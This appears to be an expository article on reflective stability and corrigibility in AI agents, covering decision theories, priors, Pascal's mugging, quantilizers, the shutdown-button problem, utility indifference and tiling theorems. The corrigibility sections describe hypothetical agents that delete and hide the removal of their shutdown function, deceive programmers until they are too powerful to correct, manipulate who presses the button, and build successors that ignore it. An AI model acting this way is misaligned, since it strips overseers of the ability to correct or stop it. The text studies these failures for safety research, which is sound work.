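The cut-off can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay, so an agent that would predictably refuse is safe. A CDT agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code, but it believes it cannot influence the researcher's prediction. If it is sure that the blackmail is coming, it concludes that refusing would lose it $150 million instead of $100 million, so it would pay $49 million to avoid a patch that makes it refuse.

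All this assumes that the agent expects only problems that are fair in Yudkowsky's sense. Even on such problems, son of CDT and UDT differ, and neither has a reason to change. In the eleven o'clock game, UDT's play wastes $1,000 by the standards of son of CDT, while son of CDT's play wastes nearly $1 million by the standards of UDT.

### Why a prior approves of itself

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, and a Bayesian agent revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. By default, Yudkowsky argues, such an agent wants its copies to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence. A standard way of scoring forecasts shows why. A forecaster who gives an event probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, so scores are zero or below and a higher score is better. An agent that believes the true probability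 is p expects this forecaster to score

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the original statement of UDT, uses the same kind of score. In its example, an algorithm predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white, and it maximizes its expected score by reporting the proportion of red balls left.

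Now let two Bayesians assign 0.9 and 0.5 to the same event. The first expects its own forecast to score 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Agent doing the judging | Expected score of the 0.9 forecast | Expected score of the 0.5 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Believes 0.5 | −1.204 | −0.693 |

Each agent prefers its own number and would give that number to a successor.

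Shared evidence often makes the difference harmless. Suppose the disputed event is that a coin lands heads two times in three, and both agents think the only alternative is one time in three. Each head then doubles the odds of the event and each tail halves them. The agents start at odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. After they see ten more heads than tails, their odds are 9,216 to 1 and 1,024 to 1, or probabilities of about 0.9999 and 0.9990, so they will agree on nearly every bet.

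This depends on one of their hypotheses being true. Abram Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021) considers a Bayesian with the same two hypotheses watching a coin that is in fact fair. The Bayesian will favour first one hypothesis and then the other, forever. Our two agents would therefore return to exactly 0.9 and 0.5 whenever heads and tails were level, which keeps happening with a fair coin. Evidence also cannot help an agent that gave the truth a probability of zero, since multiplying zero odds by anything leaves them at zero.

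### Pascal's mugging

A prior can also go wrong when the stakes in a hypothesis grow faster than its probability shrinks. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid five dollars. The carets stand for repeated operations, so 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

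Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. The magic powers need a long program, which makes the threat extremely improbable. But the number of victims adds little to the length, because the rule for computing it is short. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give pretty much 3^^^^3. An agent that uses this prior and adds up lives will hand over the five dollars unless the tiny probabilities on each side cancel exactly, and it would hand over the Earth for the same reason.

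Most people would dismiss the mugger's threat. Yudkowsky admits that he cannot say what standard he is applying when he calls the agent's answer wrong, and he notes that a mind working strictly by Solomonoff induction wouldn't look for one. Experience with muggers doesn't help the agent much. If a thousand of them turn out to be bluffing, the next one's threat may become a thousand times less probable, but he can name a much larger number by adding one more up-arrow.

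A designer could prevent the mugging by capping the utility function or by changing the prior. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky favors a prior that penalizes scenarios for leverage as well as complexity. The leverage penalty, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, makes a scenario less probable the more impact it gives one agent. The mugger's importance then depends on how strong his evidence is, not on how many lives he mentions. Yudkowsky finds the resulting state of mind odd, but other priors that resist the mugger risk rejecting even very good evidence of large stakes. Either change has to come from the designer, because the original agent would expect it to cause an enormous number of deaths.

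### Would able reasoners converge?

Moral realists think that some values are correct whatever anyone wants. If so, a good enough reasoner might discover them as it would discover general relativity, and would then correct its own bad values. *Value laden* replies that skill at answering factual questions does not supply answers about what ought to be. This reply assumes too much against realists, who think that moral questions have true answers a reasoner could find.

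A better reply grants that moral facts exist. Suppose a paperclip maximizer learns that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips. It can predict that a successor motivated by this fact would make fewer paperclips, so it rejects that successor and keeps its goal. To argue for convergence, the realist must also claim that no able reasoner can know such a fact without being motivated by it, which is a much stronger claim than that moral facts exist. The realist may call an unmotivated agent irrational, but somebody could still build one, and it could still be very good at planning.

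Convergence would not show that the values were right. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a process that revises a morality until it is perfectly self-consistent. The stopping rule depends only on the process's own state, so an error in the setup is likely to produce a false convergence.

An agent that is uncertain of its own values can correct some mistakes in them. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to one utility function and 0.4 to another, and asks its users which is right. If they name the second, it will pursue the second, a change it approved of in advance. But this correction depends on a rule that treats the users' answers as evidence. An agent that accepted only its own first guess as evidence, or only one programmer's answers, might see no reason to replace its rule. The degree of freedom is therefore still present, in the rule for learning values.

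### Using a rule and endorsing it

Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes simple belief, which is reasoning by a certain system, from reflective belief, which is endorsing that system. An agent can reason by one system and endorse another. For example, a consequentialist should endorse virtue ethics if people who cultivate virtues bring about better consequences than people who calculate consequences. Similarly, a CDT agent reasons by CDT but endorses son-of-CDT.

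Bayesians, too, can prefer probabilities other than their own. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to some huge number being prime, and has a program that answers such questions correctly 99% of the time. Its own forecast has an expected score of −0.693. If it instead assigns 0.99 to whichever answer the program gives, its expected score is −0.056. This is consistent with the earlier table, because the table compared fixed forecasts, while this forecast depends on an answer that the agent doesn't know in advance and that is correlated with the truth. An agent can also prefer the probability of a person it thinks knows more than it does, without knowing what that probability is. The agents at 0.9 and 0.5 keep their own numbers only if neither takes the other's opinion as evidence.

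Demski uses this point against the simple argument that UDT must endorse itself because it already picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, so no other policy can look better. An agent with limited computing power may not know what it will later choose, and might prefer to commit now to something tolerable. It may also expect a successor that thinks for longer to find a better policy. UDT's definition is therefore not enough to show that it is reflectively consistent.

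These cases narrow Yudkowsky's idea but don't overturn it. An agent that runs the program or thinks for longer is correcting a shortage of computation, and that shortage hurts it by its own standards, as ignorance of general relativity does. The agent in Pascal's mugging has no such shortage, and more computing power would only let it calculate the mugger's importance more precisely. Demski makes a similar allowance for values, since Bayesian reasoning doesn't prevent an agent from welcoming some changes in what it wants.

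### The choice of research topics

In Yudkowsky's account, this idea was one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied decision theory and not computer vision. A sufficiently advanced AI will in a sense repair mistakes in its vision by itself, but not mistakes in its decision theory. MIRI worked on priors for the same reason, including naturalistic induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

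The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, agreed that self-improvement won't correct these degrees of freedom but doubted that researchers had to find the right settings first. He preferred to build a system that defers to human judgment, or to what humans would judge after reflection. It could start with an imperfect decision theory and prior and later adopt the ones humans endorsed. Since such a system would have to defer to people about values anyway, he thought the same techniques should work for the other degrees of freedom.

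Christiano said that problems like Pascal's mugging don't seem to come up for agents that choose each act by predicted human approval. The reply to him, also on Yudkowsky's page, describes a programmer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging. A system that learns to predict which acts this person approves of might learn a rule like "add up the welfare of everyone affected", because it summarizes the approved acts compactly. The system would behave well in training, then give in to the first mugger it met once it was powerful. Deference leaves fewer settings to get right in advance, but it works only if the temporary settings are good enough that the agent consults people before it makes a mistake they cannot undo.

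## Which safety properties could be made stable

A designer can add a safeguard to an agent's code without making the agent want it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips. Its programmers have added a shutdown function, but the search still scores options only by how many paperclips they would produce. If the agent understands that a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, and it can edit its own code, it will delete the function, and it may hide the deletion. For the same reason, it won't copy the function into a successor.

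An agent can also lose a safeguard without changing its goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes penalizing an AI for having too much effect on the world, with the AI calculating the penalty using its own model of what is probable. If the AI rewrites that model, the penalty may change too, and a model that underestimates side effects would make drastic plans look harmless. The paper leaves this problem to later work. To last, a safeguard must therefore be one that the agent would choose to preserve, given how it makes decisions. Researchers have looked for ways to make mildness and openness to correction last in this way.

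### Mild optimization

Mild optimization means doing a task well enough without pushing to extremes. A satisficer seems mild but can approve a maximizer as its successor. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative. It starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, say 1%, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. If a human painter is equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans for painting a car pink, a 1% quantilizer picks one of the best ten at random.

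This limits the damage from harms that the utility function leaves out. Picking from the top 1% makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's results, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

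The limit also applies to the act of building a maximizer. If the baseline gives this act a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if the act ranks above all others. A satisficer's rule sets no such limit. MIRI notes that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

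Yudkowsky gives a related reason in *Mild optimization*, where the quantilizer aims at a range of outcomes instead of ranking actions. Such an agent behaves as if an adversary could make some outcomes terrible, subject to a limit on how bad doing nothing can be on average. The adversary can do the most harm by targeting outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely, since they hardly affect that average. The agent therefore avoids steering towards any single outcome, whereas a maximizing successor would steer towards one. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the quantilizer less prone than a satisficer to become a maximizer, but calls it only incremental progress.

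*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is more doubtful, saying that quantilization doesn't seem likely to tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both assessments can be right, because the protection comes from the baseline. Maximizers may not be unusual under a human baseline, since programmers often write software that picks the highest-scoring option. If one baseline action in 1,000 hands the job to a maximizer, and these actions rank highest, a 1% quantilizer will hand it over one time in ten.

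The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. An agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a maximizer at each of 10,000 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of building at least one. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

In Arbital's *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky describes the wider open problem of finding a decision rule that an agent with limited computing power can follow and that is at least reflectively consistent, preferably stable. Maximizing fails because no real agent can evaluate every option. Satisficing is wasteful as well as unstable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98 may follow the plan 97% of the time and do something worthless the other 3%, since the average, 0.9506, still meets the threshold. A "meliorizer", which changes its policy only for a better one, may find that becoming a maximizer is an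 improvement.

Capping the agent's effort would not solve this, because building a maximizer may take very little effort. A stable form of mildness would have to count the optimizing done by whatever the agent builds. The quantilizer's guarantee limits how often it builds a maximizer, but not how hard that maximizer optimizes.

### Why an agent resists correction

Corrigibility matters because designers are unlikely to specify a powerful agent's goals correctly the first time. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair safety measures that break, or report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself, so it may build new agents only if they are corrigible too.

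Stable preferences work against all of this, because an agent that wants to keep its utility function will resist having it replaced with the one its programmers intended. It might pretend to pursue the intended one until it is too powerful for anyone to correct.

Penalizing the agent for deception leaves its reason to deceive in place, so it gains by finding ways to influence its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its utility function doesn't help either if its rule for learning values is mistaken. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that must maximize people's internal satisfaction and learn from them what provides it. This AI would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist an attempt to stop it from drugging them.

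### The shutdown button and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues study the problem through a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function rewards normal work, and another rewards safe shutdown. The simplest design combines them, so that the agent scores outcomes by the shutdown function if the programmers press the button and by the normal function otherwise.

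This agent wants its successors to obey the button, because a successor that ignored it would score badly whenever someone pressed it. But the agent also cares whether anyone presses it. If it expects to score 10 from normal work and 5 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If the scores are reversed, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its programmers. Making the two scores equal at the start helps only until the agent's prospects change, for example when a setback makes shutdown the better option.

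Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, keeps the two equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the shutdown score includes a correction equal to

(expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if someone presses).

The agent then expects the same total utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't sacrifice any utility to influence the button. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. But it no longer has an incentive to ensure that its successors shut down.

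Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would cost it one unit of normal utility. With numbers chosen for illustration, its calculation is as follows:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,000,100 |
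| Corrected total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

Even if someone presses the button, the agent prefers the machines that ignore it, because the correction fully compensates the agent for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm. The simple combination keeps the shutdown behaviour in successors but gives the agent a motive to control the button. Indifference removes that motive but no longer keeps the behaviour in successors.

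The corrected agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 if heads and 0 if tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10, as though the arm guaranteed heads.

Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure with the machinery, but his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues suspect a deeper problem. They want the agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour and otherwise maximize normal utility, but passing it on reduces normal utility, and they don't know how much the agent should be willing to give up. Setting no limit is a poor answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.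 Later work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found learning agents that don't learn to prevent interruptions, but according to Arbital it assumed that the agents could not modify themselves.

### The dispute over whether corrigibility can last

Yudkowsky believes these failures reflect a general conflict between corrigibility and intelligence. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post, reprints the argument from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. It calls corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it runs counter to how general intelligence works. An agent solves hard problems by finding plans that nobody anticipated and by getting around obstacles, and a programmer's restriction is also an obstacle. Training an AI to accept correction may teach it a behaviour that only resembles corrigibility, and the difference could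 become dangerous as the AI grows more capable. MIRI held workshops on the button problem with strong mathematicians, and nobody produced a really good idea. The post treats this failure as only moderate evidence that no solution exists, because the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

Paul Christiano expects corrigibility to reinforce itself in an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences. Those preferences normally include being able to understand and correct the agent. If the agent is less corrigible than the overseer would like, it has misjudged those preferences and has a reason to improve. Its successors should then be more corrigible than it is, so designers need only get close enough to corrigibility for this process to begin. Christiano compares the acceptable designs to a broad basin, in which errors tend to shrink.

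Whether this works depends on what the first agent wants. Suppose an AI permits shutdown but makes things sound better than they are in its reports. If it wants people to be in control, it will see these reports as a flaw and build a more honest successor. If it wants people to *feel* in control, it will see nothing to fix and may build a more persuasive successor. Both agents might look roughly corrigible in a test. Christiano's side can reply that people may still catch such an error while the agent is weak and mostly honest. That is a good reason to begin early, but the correction then depends on people noticing the error as well as on the agent wanting to fix it.

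Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions the kind of preference that Yudkowsky's argument assumes. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he doubts that any utility function over future states could make an agent leave its off-switch alone, repair it if it breaks, and never try to get it pressed. Whether people can turn an AI off when they want to is a fact about the whole course of events, so he considers preferences that are not only about how things end up. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes Yudkowsky's pessimism to his expectation that advanced AI will care only about the future, especially the distant future.

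A commenter disputed this reading of Yudkowsky and gave a different argument for pessimism. An AI that wants more people to live will want its successors to want that too, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection. Similarly, someone who hates picking up insects may be happy to let another person do it. A rule such as "I never disable the button" has the same problem, since an agent could follow it and still build a machine that disables the button.

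Byrnes's best answer is to make the preference about the world. An AI that wants a person to have power eventually might lock her up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. That plan would be ruled out if the AI wanted her to keep power continuously, and such an AI would also want its successors to respect her power. The commenter agreed that such preferences can survive self-modification, so the disagreement is more about whether anyone can state a suitable preference than about stability.

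Another participant wanted the trade-off with the agent's other goals written down. If an AI gains 1 point for each patient it cures and loses 1,000 for taking power from its overseer, it will take power if doing so lets it cure 1,001 more patients. If nothing can outweigh the overseer's power, the AI may devote all its resources to guarding it, much like the agent that keeps checking its shutdown function. Byrnes offered the idea as a toy example, not a plan, and his *Foom & Doom 2* predicts ruthless, badly misaligned AI unless there is a conceptual breakthrough.

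*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that their worry has real force but argues that people need not build AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. This argument seems most plausible for systems of intermediate capability. However, short-sighted agents are often less useful. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that goals concerned with at most the next time step are often corrigible but perform worse, and that existing techniques recover only part of the loss. Developers under competitive pressure may not accept the remaining loss.

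### Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. This drops the assumption that an agent must prefer either later or earlier shutdown. Thornley proves that, with some other conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how probable each trajectory length is.

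Suppose an agent is equally likely to shut down early, after making 10 paperclips, or late, after making 100. It can block the early shutdown by giving up one paperclip. An ordinary maximizer does so because this raises its expected total from 55 to 99. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes separately for each lifespan. Giving up the paperclip would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in the short life and 99 instead of 100 in the long one, so it doesn't block the shutdown.

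The heavy machinery is a harder test. If making the machines obey the button means one fewer paperclip at every run length, and otherwise affects only how long the system runs, an agent that ignores the probabilities of different run lengths has no reason to give up the paperclip. It also has no reason to give up paperclips to make the machines resist. Its successors may then obey the button or not, depending on which option yields more paperclips at each run length.

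*Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance. The method obtains the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving anything up. Scoring actions by these predictions removes the benefit of actually resisting updates, since the agent already gets credit as if it had resisted without any sacrifice. The approach partly resembles utility indifference, so the successor requirement of Soares and colleagues is a natural test for it as well. To pass, the transformed goal must give the agent a reason to make new agents accept updates, even when this requires a small sacrifice.

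### Tiling theorems

The proposals above are attempts to find a goal that would make an agent keep a safeguard. Tiling research is about the more general question of when one agent can trust the next. Early work on agents that act only on proof ran into the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only when the same proof system proves an action safe. The agent must then assume that whatever this system proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that if a system of this kind proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that proved this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The agent can trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then the proof systems would keep getting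 weaker along a long chain of agents.

Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues use this observation to prove results for updateless decision theory (UDT). In their terms, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other agent in any of a given set of ways.

In Demski and colleagues' model, a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions modify the policy, and each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. UDT 1.1, one of the theory's two versions, chooses the whole policy in one calculation. This makes it easy to show that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only outward behaviour affects the payoff. Demski and colleagues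 find this result unsatisfying because the single calculation settles everything, so there is no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and on each turn it knows which turn it is on but can't remember any earlier choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability r, green is worth $10 × (1 − r) and red is worth $5 × r. It will press red whenever r is above 2/3, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. An agent that expects such problems has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

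Their Theorem 3 states that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

1. *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification.
2. *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a modification is worth as much as its harmless double would be if the agent were going to give the fixed response anyway.
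3. *Faith in Joint Argmax*: for any two observations, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second response to its own calculation of the best pair as by naming the best pair outright.
4. *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response it would choose for the second observation alone also belongs to the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

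The proof compares a modification with the best the agent can do without one. By fairness, the modification is worth as much as its double together with the fixed response, which cannot be worth more than the best pair of responses. Faith in Joint Argmax means that the agent loses nothing by leaving the second response to its own calculation. The last two assumptions equate that calculation with the choice the agent already expects to make, so it gains nothing by modifying itself to give a fixed response.

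Much of the proof depends on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the best second response is worth 10, but the agent values "whatever I work out later" at only 8, because it might make a mistake. It would rather fix the response now, and the proof fails. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong" and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. Assuming this nearly defeats the purpose, which was to explain how an agent can trust decisions it cannot foresee. They present their results as mathematical sketches and note that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself.

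The theorem also establishes only consistency, not stability. "Does not strictly prefer" allows ties, so the agent may approve a modification that is as good by its own utility function as staying unchanged. It could therefore remove a safeguard that adds nothing to its utility. In any case, the theorem concerns a decision rule that both a paperclip maximizer and a safe agent could follow.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens the strongest assumption. If the agent undervalues its later calculation by at most some amount ε, and the other assumptions hold, then no modification looks more than ε better than staying as it is. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero for an agent that learns from experience. One of these conditions is that the probabilities the agent gives to its responses after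 one observation don't depend on its response after another. The paper offers two ways to do without this condition, one of which requires the agent to keep exploring.

The paper calls its result reflectively stable, but the agent's preference for modifying itself disappears only on average and, as before, the agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same. An average can also hide individual failures. If the agent strongly preferred a modification only at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would do so 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the time, and the share would keep falling. That is a good result for a learner that can recover from its mistakes, but an agent that can permanently rewrite itself might do so in the first round.
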